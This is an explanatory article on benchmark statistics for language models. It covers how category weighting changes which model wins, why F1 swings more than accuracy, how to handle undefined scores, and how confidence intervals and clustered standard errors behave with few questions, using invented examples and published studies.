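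Difficulty labels can also be unreliable. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty ratings given by GPQA-Diamond's question writers and how difficult the questions were for models. *QCBench* (2025), a test of chemistry calculations, first sorted its problems by difficulty using simple features such as length, and the leading models did unexpectedly well on some of the supposedly harder ones. Most of these unexpected results disappeared when another language model rated the difficulty instead. This suggests that the original labels were poor, but replacing labels after an unexpected result also makes it easier to get the expected one.

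### How weighting changes the winner

An overall score usually combines category scores in one of two ways. The pooled mean, or micro-average, counts every question equally. The equal-weight mean, or macro-average, is the average of the category scores, so a category of eight questions counts as much as one of 40. In the running example, all the categories are the same size, so both methods give A 75% and B 62.5%.

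Consider another invented test, with 40 easy questions and eight hard ones:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (40) | 38 (95%) | 34 (85%) |
| Hard questions (8) | 2 (25%) | 5 (62.5%) |
| Pooled mean | **83%** | 81% |
| Equal-weight mean | 60% | **74%** |

C wins on the pooled mean and D on the equal-weight mean. Both results are correct descriptions of the same answers. If easy questions have a weight of w and hard ones 1 − w, C's lead is

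0.10w − 0.375(1 − w) = 0.475w − 0.375

This is positive only when w is above 79%. The pooled mean gives the easy questions a weight of 40/48, or 83%, which is just enough for C to win.

The weights can change which model wins only if each model is better in at least one category. If C had been ahead on both kinds of question, it would have won with any weights. How much the weights matter in practice therefore depends on how often the better model differs between categories.

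Models change order between question categories fairly often. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested 15 models on about 33,000 English questions from existing benchmarks, and 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. In Testoni and Calixto's study, DeepSeek-R1-70B beat the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B by 84% to 74% on diagnosis questions but lost by 63% to 72% on questions about procedures. The gap between models can be far wider on a single question. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), models averaged 62.8% accuracy on one question but ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%.

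Reversals in small categories are much weaker evidence. B beats A in arithmetic by six questions to five, which is almost no evidence that B is better at arithmetic. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that most ways of choosing ten questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, couldn't reliably rank two models unless their accuracies on the full benchmark differed by almost 15 points.

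Overall rankings can also stay nearly the same when the category weights change. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 models for analyzing genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. The rankings from the pooled and equal-weight means had a correlation of 0.988, where 1 means an identical order. When models differ widely in overall quality, as they often do in large comparisons, most pairs keep their order whatever the weights. The weights matter most for models with close scores, such as C and D, and buyers often have to choose between models like these.

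Even a single model's average can change a good deal depending on how the answers are weighted. Matheson and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.6% when every answer counts equally and 84.0% when each of the 232 questions does. The first figure is higher because some questions apply to nearly every patient and others to only a few, and the models did better on the common ones. The 157 questions with at least 20 answers averaged 91.5%, which implies an average of about 68% for the other 75. Weighting the six categories in the table equally, rather than the 157 questions, would lower the 91.5% to 85.6%, mostly because the four timing questions would then make up a sixth of the score.

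Matheson and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy by category and by question, because a single average can hide failures on rare but difficult questions. Weighting the categories equally is not necessarily fairer. In *OrbitAI*, equal weights would raise the score of the model without access to the documents from 23% to 36%, because a third of the score would then come from questions it could get right by declining to answer.

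For a buyer, the best weight for each category is its share of the work the model will do. If 90% of requests will be easy, C is ahead by 5 points, and if half will be hard, D is ahead by 14. Mistakes on hard questions may also do more harm than mistakes on easy ones, which is a reason to give hard questions more weight than their share.

Giving a small category more weight also makes the result less certain. The standard error of C's score is about 4 points for the pooled mean and 8 for the equal-weight mean, because eight questions determine half of the equal-weight mean. If C and D had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of D's 14-point lead would be about 12 points. That lead comes entirely from three hard questions, since D did worse than C on the easy ones.

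## Why do precision, recall and F1 swing more than accuracy?

The choice of metric can also make scores look uneven. Changing a single answer can move a category's precision, recall or F1 more than its accuracy. These metrics can also differ greatly between two categories even when the model is equally good at both.

### The four counts behind F1

When a model decides which clauses in a contract to flag for a lawyer, a confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes:

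| | Model flags it | Model leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A lawyer should see it** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), or miss |
| **No lawyer needs to see it** | False positive (FP), or false alarm | True negative (TN) |

The scores are fractions of these counts:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

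The F1 formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, written in terms of counts. It doesn't include true negatives (TN), so correctly not flagging a harmless clause doesn't add to the score.

Suppose a category in a new invented test has 12 clauses, four of which a lawyer should see. A model flags three of the four, plus one harmless clause. That gives three true positives, one false negative, one false positive and seven true negatives. The table shows the resulting accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and how one more mistake would change them.

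| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 83% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One more miss | 75% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| One more false alarm | 75% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Either mistake lowers accuracy by 8 points. The extra miss lowers F1 by 18 points, because it subtracts 2 from the numerator but only 1 from the denominator. The false alarm lowers F1 by 8 points, because it only adds 1 to the denominator.

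Reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, use a different score, also called F1. It compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer. If the reference is "Treaty of Utrecht" and the model writes "Treaty of Utrecht in 1713", three of its five words match, so precision is 0.6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.75. Each question gets its own F1, and the test score is their mean, so the usual standard error of a mean works for this kind of F1.

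### Fewer questions behind each score

Accuracy in the contract example uses all 12 clauses. Recall uses only the four that a lawyer should see, and precision uses only the four that the model flagged. F1 uses the five clauses in at least one of those groups. With so few items, the standard error is about 11 points for accuracy, 22 for recall and 17 for F1. If a test had six categories like this one, all equally hard, chance alone would give their accuracies an SD of about 11 points and their F1 scores an SD of about 17.

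The number of items used to calculate precision also depends on how many the model flags. A model that flags only one clause will have a precision of either 0 or 1.

A larger test can have the same problem. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) reports a test in which the language model BERT looked for suggestions among 833 sentences from a software forum. BERT found 77 of the 87 suggestions and wrongly flagged 44 other sentences, for an accuracy of 93.5% and an F1 of 0.74. The 95% margin of error is less than 2 points for accuracy but nearly 7 for F1, because F1 is calculated from only 131 of the sentences and leaves out the 702 that BERT was right not to flag.

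### How the share of true cases changes F1

A model's F1 can change with the share of items it should flag, even if its ability stays the same. Suppose a model flags 80% of the items it should flag (a recall of 0.8) and 20% of those it shouldn't (a false-alarm rate of 0.2). If it should flag 50 of 100 items, it will have 40 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, so its F1 is 80/100 = 0.80. If it should flag only 10, it will have 8 true positives, 2 misses and 18 false alarms, so its F1 is 16/36 = 0.44.

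In general, with a share s of true cases, a recall of r and a false-alarm rate of f,

F1 = 2sr / [s(1 + r) + (1 − s)f]

| Share of true cases | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The last column shows why an F1 score means little on its own. When 80% of the items are true cases, a program that flags every item gets 0.89, higher than the model's 0.86.

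The drop comes entirely from precision. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that precision depends on the share of true cases, while recall and the false-alarm rate don't. When true cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true positives.

Accuracy stays at 80% in the table only because the model is right equally often about both kinds of item. Accuracy is a weighted average of those two rates, so when they differ, it also changes with the share of true cases. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an extreme example in which 1% of the items are true cases. A rule that never flags anything is then 99% accurate but has an F1 of 0.

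In a small test, the share of true cases in each category often depends on which items the writer happened to pick. The model in the contract example has a recall of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 8. At those rates, its F1 would be about 0.63 in a category with two true cases out of 12 and about 0.83 in a category with eight out of 12.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) saw this effect in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, where they asked five language models whether pieces of writing showed each of five personality traits. The gap between a model's precision on "present" and "absent" answers mostly followed how common the trait was in the dataset. On a set of essays where each trait was present about half the time, this gap was close to zero, but recall still differed widely between the two answers.

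*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that this makes F1 a poor way to choose between language models that grade other models' answers. It recommends balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items not flagged. Balanced accuracy would be 0.80 in every row of the table above.

Balanced accuracy is better for comparing a model's performance across categories, but someone who has to read everything the model flags will care about precision. If a tenth of the items are true cases, 18 of the 26 flagged items will be false alarms, and balanced accuracy doesn't show that. An evaluator can serve both purposes by reporting recall and the false-alarm rate, which let readers calculate F1 for the share of true cases they expect in their own work. Balanced accuracy is also unsteady in small categories, and one more miss in the contract example would lower it by 12.5 points.

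### When there is nothing to divide by

Recall is undefined when a category has no true cases, and precision is undefined when the model flags nothing. This happens often in small categories. If a tenth of all items are true cases, a category of 12 items drawn at random will contain no true cases 28% of the time.

Whether F1 is defined can depend on how it is calculated. If a model flags none of the 12 clauses, its precision is 0/0, so a program can't take the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The formula based on counts gives 0/(0 + 0 + 4) = 0, a sensible score for a model that missed all four true cases. Baygin and colleagues list F1 itself as undefined only when there are no true cases and the model flags nothing, in which case the model has made no mistakes.

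When a score is undefined, the Python library scikit-learn replaces it with 0 by default and shows a warning, but users can choose 1 or "not a number" instead. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.80 in five categories, and correctly flags nothing in a sixth category that has no true cases. The average over the six is 0.67 if the undefined score counts as 0 and 0.83 if it counts as 1. Leaving the category out gives 0.80. A table that reports only the average should therefore include the rule used for undefined scores.

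### Two scores called macro F1

An evaluator can combine F1 across categories in the same two ways as accuracy. Micro F1 is a single score calculated from the total counts for all categories. Macro F1 usually means the average of the categories' F1 scores.

The same terms apply when a model sorts items into several classes, with each class in turn treated as the true one. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, give an example with 100 items in three classes:

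| Class | Items | Correctly classified | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 74 | 70 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 19 | 15 | 0.83 |

Micro F1 is 0.87, the same as accuracy. The two are always equal when each item has exactly one label, because every wrong answer is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Macro F1 is 0.69, because the smallest class counts as much as the largest. It is also less stable. Correctly classifying one of the class 1 items that the model put in class 2 would raise accuracy by 1 point and macro F1 by 4.

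A third version, weighted F1, weights each class's F1 score by the number of items in that class. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) found no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy, and showed that extra errors can sometimes raise weighted F1.

"Macro F1" itself has two meanings. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers average the F1 scores, while others average precision and recall separately and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. These can rank models differently. Suppose two categories have four true cases each:

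| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Finds 1 of 4, no false alarms | Finds 2 of 4, 2 false alarms |
| Category 2 | Finds 4 of 4, 12 false alarms | Finds 2 of 4, 2 false alarms |
| Average of the F1 scores | 0.40 | **0.50** |
| F1 of the averages | **0.63** | 0.50 |

E has an F1 of 0.40 in both categories, so 0.63 is a strange summary of its performance. The figure is high because E has perfect precision in one category and perfect recall in the other, and averaging precision and recall separately hides that E never has both in the same category.

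Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the average of the F1 scores, and that the gap can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 200 of 10,200 items right. Its F1 is 0.02 for both classes, but the F1 of the averages is 0.50. The gap is usually much smaller, and in Takahashi and colleagues' example it is 0.002. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least say which formula they used.

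### How wide the error bar on F1 should be

Most methods for calculating an interval for the F1 of a confusion matrix start from a simpler number, the share of true positives among all the items that count towards F1:

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), and F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

J is an ordinary proportion. In the contract example it is 3/5, which gives an F1 of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The methods below give very different 95% ranges for that score:

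| Method | 95% range for F1 |
|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.41 to 1.09 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.26 to 0.97 |
| Wilson, direct | 0.27 to 0.93 |
| Wilson, indirect | 0.37 to 0.94 |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 1 |
| Dirichlet posterior | 0.31 to 0.90 |

The delta method multiplies the standard error of J by the rate at which F1 changes as J changes. Here the standard error of J is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22 and the rate is 2/(1 + 0.6)² ≈ 0.78, so the standard error of F1 is about 0.17. A range of 1.96 standard errors on each side of F1 extends past 1, the highest value F1 can take. The method also gives a range of zero width for a model that makes no mistakes.

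Wilson's method gives the range of true values that would make the observed score unsurprising, recalculating the standard error for each candidate value. Lam and colleagues apply it either directly to F1 or to J, in which case they then convert the ends of the range to F1. Clopper–Pearson also starts from J but uses exact binomial probabilities.

The bootstrap draws 12 clauses at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and calculates F1. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval, leaving out 2.5% at each end. In this example, about 3% of the draws contain no true positives and score 0, and about 11% contain no mistakes and score 1, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. If the model had made no mistakes, every draw would score 1 and the interval would have no width.

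Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Dirichlet posterior, a Bayesian method. It first treats every combination of the four proportions (TP, FP, FN and TN) as equally likely, then updates this assumption with the observed counts. A program adds 1 to each count, draws thousands of plausible sets of proportions and calculates F1 for each. The starting assumption puts the median F1 at about 0.45 before any data. With only five relevant items, this is enough to pull the median for the contract example down to 0.67, below the observed 0.75.

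Bowyer and colleagues tested coverage by simulating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. The Bayesian intervals contained the true F1 about as often as they should, while the bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely. The experiment favoured the Bayesian method because the true proportions came from the distribution the method assumes. But when they repeated their experiments with other distributions, Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of methods based on the ordinary standard error.

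Lam and colleagues simulated a million 25-item tests with the true F1 fixed at 0.80 and, on average, half the items true cases. The delta method's 95% intervals contained the true F1 90.5% of the time. Clopper–Pearson's did so 97.6% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Both Wilson methods came within 0.2 percentage points of 95%. Their intervals averaged about 0.33 to 0.37 wide, so even a good method leaves a lot of uncertainty with 25 items.

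Reliable intervals are even harder to calculate for macro F1. When one of three classes made up 80% of the items, Takahashi and colleagues' delta-method intervals contained the true macro F1 only 79% of the time with 25 items, and 91% with 100. For a single small category, either the indirect Wilson method or the Dirichlet posterior is a reasonable choice. The posterior has the advantage of extending easily to macro F1, since a program can draw an F1 for every category and average them.

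### Five chatbots and 24 datasets

F1 can also mislead when one of its counts is missing. In *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer’s disease datasets*, Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots in spring 2025 to list datasets for Alzheimer's research. They checked the suggestions by hand and used the 24 datasets they kept as the answer key.

| Chatbot | Datasets found | Recall | F1 |
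|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20 | 83% | 0.91 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 33% | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 5 | 21% | 0.34 |
| Copilot | 5 | 21% | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 8% | 0.15 |

Every chatbot has a precision of 100% because Singhal and colleagues removed the false positives before counting. They acknowledge this and say that all five chatbots suggested unsuitable datasets, ChatGPT and Gemini most often. With precision fixed at 1, F1 equals 2 × recall / (1 + recall), so it adds no information beyond recall. If DeepSeek had also suggested 16 unsuitable datasets, counting them would lower its F1 to 0.67.

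Recall is probably too high as well. The answer key came from the chatbots' own suggestions, so a dataset that none of them mentioned doesn't count as a miss.

DeepSeek had significantly better recall than each of the other models. After a correction for multiple comparisons, no other pair differed significantly, not even Perplexity and ChatGPT, with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.15.

### Thirteen requirements and one true case

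*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find faults in engineering requirements, which state what a system must do. Human evaluators judged 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station against seven quality criteria, such as whether each was complete and unambiguous. Two more labels covered requirements with no issues and issues that fitted no criterion. Applying all nine labels to each requirement gave 117 yes-or-no judgments, of which about 26% were true issues.

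Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did the task 100 times. In a typical run it found about 10 of the 30 issues and raised about 10 false alarms, for an accuracy of 74% and an F1 of 0.40. As Shefa and colleagues point out, a model that flagged nothing would also be 74% accurate. Its F1 would be 0, so F1 is the more informative score here. F1 also varied much more. Over the 100 runs it ranged from 0.17 to 0.57 (SD about 9 points), while accuracy ranged from 67% to 80% (SD 3 points).

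The results for each criterion are based on very few true cases. We can work out how many from the published error rates, because each rate must be a fraction of 13 requirements.

| Criterion | True issues out of 13 | Median accuracy | Median recall | Median F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 10 | 46% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Correct | 9 | 38% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
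| Unambiguous | 4 | 69% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Appropriate | 2 | 85% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Complete | 2 | 77% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Singular | 2 | 77% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Necessary | 1 | 77% | 0.00 | Undefined | 0.14 |

Shefa and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 on only one unnecessary requirement, which it missed in all 100 runs. They conclude that the model completely fails to detect unnecessary requirements. The runs are convincing evidence that it misses this one, but almost no evidence of how it would do on others.

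The evidence about correctness is stronger, because the model usually found only one of nine issues. Its precision on this criterion was 1.00, but it usually flagged only one requirement per run.

Appropriateness has the highest F1 partly because of how the study treated undefined values. The model found one of the two issues in about 58 runs and neither in the other 42. Shefa and colleagues treat F1 as undefined when precision and recall are both zero, and their reported mean of 0.64 is only possible if they left out the runs where the model found neither issue. Calculating F1 from counts gives those runs a 0, which would lower the mean to about 0.37. The same rule excludes necessity, the criterion with the worst results, from their F1 chart.

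The ranking of the criteria by F1 also depends heavily on the share of true cases. Conformity has the second-highest F1, 0.59, but flagging all 13 requirements would have scored 0.87. The F1 for completeness is lower, at 0.50, but well above the 0.27 from flagging everything.

Shefa and colleagues repeated the test with 20 requirements that students had written in 20 minutes. All ten models had a higher F1 on this set, and OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 0.43 to 0.75. The researchers suggest that models do better when the faults are easier to see. GPT-5 did find a larger share of the issues and raised fewer false alarms, but issues were also more common in the second set. The published rates imply that about 58% of the judgments involved a true issue, up from 26%. That change alone would have raised GPT-5's F1 to about 0.57, which accounts for nearly half of the improvement.

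Accuracy moved the other way for several models. Claude Opus 4.1 found 17% of the issues in the students' requirements, compared with 3% in the first set, but its accuracy fell from 65% to 47% because the students' requirements had many more issues and it missed most of them.

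## How wide should the error bar be when there are few questions?

An error bar for accuracy should be simpler than one for F1, because accuracy is a plain average. Statisticians call the textbook 95% interval for accuracy the Wald interval:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions. The formula gave a sensible range of 63% to 87% for A's 48 answers, but it often gives impossible results for a single category of eight questions.

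### Where the textbook interval fails

A got all eight fact-recall questions right. With p = 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 8) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This is too narrow, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get all eight right 43% of the time.

A got seven of the eight questions about definitions right, which gives an interval from 65% to 110%. With n questions, the upper end passes 100% whenever the accuracy is above n/(n + 1.96²) but below 100%. With eight questions, this happens at six or seven right answers. Only two of A's six categories, arithmetic and table reading, have an interval that stays between 0% and 100% and is wider than zero.

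Larger tests have the same problem when scores are high. GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval, which gives an interval from 94% to 102%. Bowyer and colleagues found both failures in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition.

Cutting the interval off at 100% doesn't solve the problem, because the formula calculates the standard error as if the observed score were the true accuracy. A lucky high score therefore makes the interval too narrow as well as too high. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the textbook interval from eight questions contains it only 56% of the time.

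Some evaluators replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from few values. For eight questions the number is 2.36. This widens the interval unless the estimated standard error is zero, in which case the interval still has zero width.

### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval (1927) avoids this mistake by recalculating the standard error for each candidate accuracy, as it does for F1. It includes a candidate if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors.

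A answered all eight fact-recall questions correctly. If its true accuracy were 60%, the standard error for eight questions would be 17 points, and a perfect score would be 2.3 standard errors above the true accuracy. That is over the limit of 1.96, so 60% is outside the interval. If the true accuracy were 68%, a perfect score would be almost exactly 1.96 standard errors above it, so 68% is the lower end of the interval. The upper end is 100%.

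Nobody has to test the candidates one by one, because the two ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation. With z = 1.96, they are the centre plus and minus the half-width:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²] / (1 + z²/n)

For A's 36 out of 48, the centre is 73.1% and the half-width is 11.9 points, so the interval runs from 61% to 85%. B's interval runs from 48% to 75%.

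The Wilson interval's centre is slightly closer to 50% than A's score of 75%. It is the score A would have with about four extra answers, half of them right. A simpler method, the Agresti–Coull interval, adds two right and two wrong answers and applies the textbook formula. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, prefers it for its simplicity. Like the Wilson interval, it gives 61% to 85% for A, but for eight right answers out of eight its upper end is 104%, so the Wilson interval is better for small categories.

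### The Bayesian interval

Like the Dirichlet posterior for F1, a Bayesian interval for accuracy usually starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the true accuracy is θ, the probability of a particular set of s right and f wrong answers is θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ. Multiplying the starting assumption by this probability, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives a curve called the Beta posterior:

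Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

The posterior distribution for A's accuracy is Beta(37, 13). The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 61% to 85%, the same as the Wilson interval after rounding.

The two intervals mean different things even when the numbers agree. Wilson's 95%, as with any confidence interval, is how often the method works: if we repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain A's true accuracy. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that this particular interval contains A's true accuracy, given the starting assumption.

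The table also includes the bootstrap and Clopper–Pearson methods from the F1 comparison. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for eight out of eight is 63%, because a model with 63% accuracy would answer all eight correctly 2.5% of the time.

| Method | A overall (36 of 48) | Fact recall (8 of 8) | Table reading (3 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 63% to 87% | 100% to 100% | 4% to 71% |
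| Bootstrap | 63% to 88% | 100% to 100% | 13% to 75% |
| Wilson | 61% to 85% | 68% to 100% | 14% to 69% |
| Beta posterior | 61% to 85% | 66% to 99.7% | 14% to 70% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 60% to 86% | 63% to 100% | 9% to 76% |

For the whole test, the choice of method moves each end of the error bar by only a few points. The choice matters far more when a model has a perfect score in one category, where the textbook and bootstrap intervals both have zero width.

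Even with the better methods, A's true accuracy in table reading could be anywhere from 14% to 69%, so these eight questions can't show whether A reads most tables correctly. The 95% also applies to each interval separately. If each of the six category intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true accuracy, the chance that at least one misses is about 26%.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage for accuracy on simulated tests of the same four sizes they used for F1, from 3 to 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 tests of each size for each accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should.

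The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage even in small tests. The set-up suited the Bayesian method, as it did with F1. When Bowyer and colleagues instead drew the true accuracies from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as they added questions.

Arawjo ran similar simulations in 2026 for tests of up to 100 questions, with 12 true accuracies from 2% to 98%. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval whose starting assumption adds half a correct answer and half an incorrect answer, instead of one of each.

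| Method | 15 questions | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| With the t-distribution | 72.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

These averages make the textbook method look worse than it would at less extreme accuracies, because seven of the 12 accuracies were at most 10% or at least 90%, where it does worst. Arawjo also drew small samples of questions from real benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true score. The textbook intervals contained that score 85% of the time with 15 questions and 95% with 100, while Wilson's stayed at about 96%.

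The textbook method does fairly well for a score like A's. If the true accuracy is 75% and there are 48 questions, the exact coverage is 92% for the textbook interval and 94% for Wilson's. But strong models often score above 90%, and an evaluator can't know beforehand whether a model will.

Anglin found that the textbook and bootstrap intervals did much worse when the true accuracy was near 100%. With a true accuracy of 95% and 20 questions, each interval contained the true accuracy 66% of the time. With ten questions, this fell to 40% for the textbook interval and 38% for the bootstrap. When the bootstrap interval missed, it was usually entirely above the true accuracy, which made the model look better than it was. Wilson's method did better, but its coverage still fell as low as 89%, with 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%.

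The textbook method can fail even more often when, on most tasks, a model either always succeeds or always fails. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation based on their tests of models that operate phone apps. With three attempts at a task, the textbook interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, because it had zero width after three successes or three failures. The Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

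### When the textbook formula is good enough

Miller recommends the textbook formula and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. This advice relies on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of many independent scores follows a bell-shaped curve. Miller says the test must have a large number of questions, and most of the benchmarks in the paper have thousands. For a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions, the centre of Wilson's interval differs from the score by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

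Bowyer and colleagues agree that the textbook method works with thousands of questions. But they object that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests. That is a good reason to use Wilson's interval for right-or-wrong scores on tests of any size.

Unlike Wilson's, the textbook formula also works for partial credit. For small tests with scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends using a logarithm to stretch the scale so that 0 and 1 are infinitely far away, calculating a t-interval on the stretched scale, and converting its endpoints back. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true mean about 95% of the time at every test size from 15 to 100.

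Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 questions, and with more questions a simple formula works just as well when the metric is accuracy. Anglin repairs the bootstrap by adding one right and one wrong answer before resampling, which is useful for metrics that have no simple formula.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not analyze any of A's categories. Arawjo says the paper needed a cutoff to focus its analysis, and that the simulations only loosely informed the choice of 15. The rule seems too strict for estimating one model's accuracy. Anglin found that Wilson's interval and similar ones were accurate with only ten answers, and an interval from 14% to 69% conveys the uncertainty better than a score of 38% alone.

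### Three standard errors for the same 75%

All these intervals are calculated as if A's 48 questions were drawn independently from one large pool. But the test has exactly eight questions in each of six categories, and A does better in some categories than in others. How this affects the standard error depends on what a new test would contain.

| What a new test would contain | SE of A's accuracy |
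|---|---|
| Eight new questions in each of the same six categories | 5.9 points |
| 48 new questions from one pool, whatever their category | 6.3 points |
| Eight new questions in each of six new categories | 9.1 points |

The first row is calculated with the categories held fixed. Every new test would have the same mix of easy and hard categories, so only the choice of questions within each category matters. The sampling variances of A's six category scores, from the earlier test for real differences between categories, add up to 0.125. The overall score is the mean of those six scores, so its variance is 0.125/6² ≈ 0.0035. Its standard error is the square root of that, 0.059, or 5.9 points.

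The second row is calculated without using the categories. Its value is slightly larger because a new set of 48 questions might happen to include more fact recall and less table reading.

The third row treats the six categories as a sample of all the categories the test could have had. The standard error of their mean score is the SD of the six category scores divided by √6, or 22.4/√6 ≈ 9.1 points. This standard error includes both the variation within categories and the real differences between them.

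Anglin suggests choosing between fixed and sampled categories by asking whether the test material is all of what the model will face or a sample of it. D'Oro and colleagues treat the 15 apps in their benchmark as fixed because they chose the apps deliberately. The same reasoning suits most tests with named categories. If a buyer needs a model for these six kinds of question in equal amounts, 5.9 points is the right standard error, and Wilson's interval, which ignores the categories, will be slightly too wide. Someone who wants to predict how A would do at other kinds of work needs the third row.

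Even if an error bar treats a benchmark's top-level categories as fixed, it may still need to account for sampling at the levels below them. D'Oro and colleagues' benchmark has 387 types of task within its 15 apps. In their simulations, a bootstrap that redrew only the repeated attempts at each task produced intervals that contained the true value 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when the bootstrap also redrew the app's data, appearance and starting screen, and to 95% when it redrew the types of task as well.

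### Questions that come in groups

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. Statisticians call these groups clusters. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage tell you less than ten questions about ten passages. Miller adjusts the standard error with this formula:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

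The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores and s̄ is the overall mean. A pair adds to the sum if both scores are on the same side of the mean and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, the sum will be close to zero and the standard error will hardly change. If they are always identical, each cluster counts as a single question.

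Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

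The standard error tripled for DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, but rose by only a tenth for RACE-H, which has about three.

Clusters like these matter even if the categories are fixed. If all eight table-reading questions referred to the same table, A's score could change a lot on another test, which would probably use a different table.

The effect depends on the number of questions in each cluster, B, and on the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters, ρ. With clusters of equal size, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by about 1 + ρ(B − 1). If A's categories are the clusters, ρ is about 0.15 and B is 8, so the variance roughly doubles. The 48 questions then contain about as much information as 23 independent ones.

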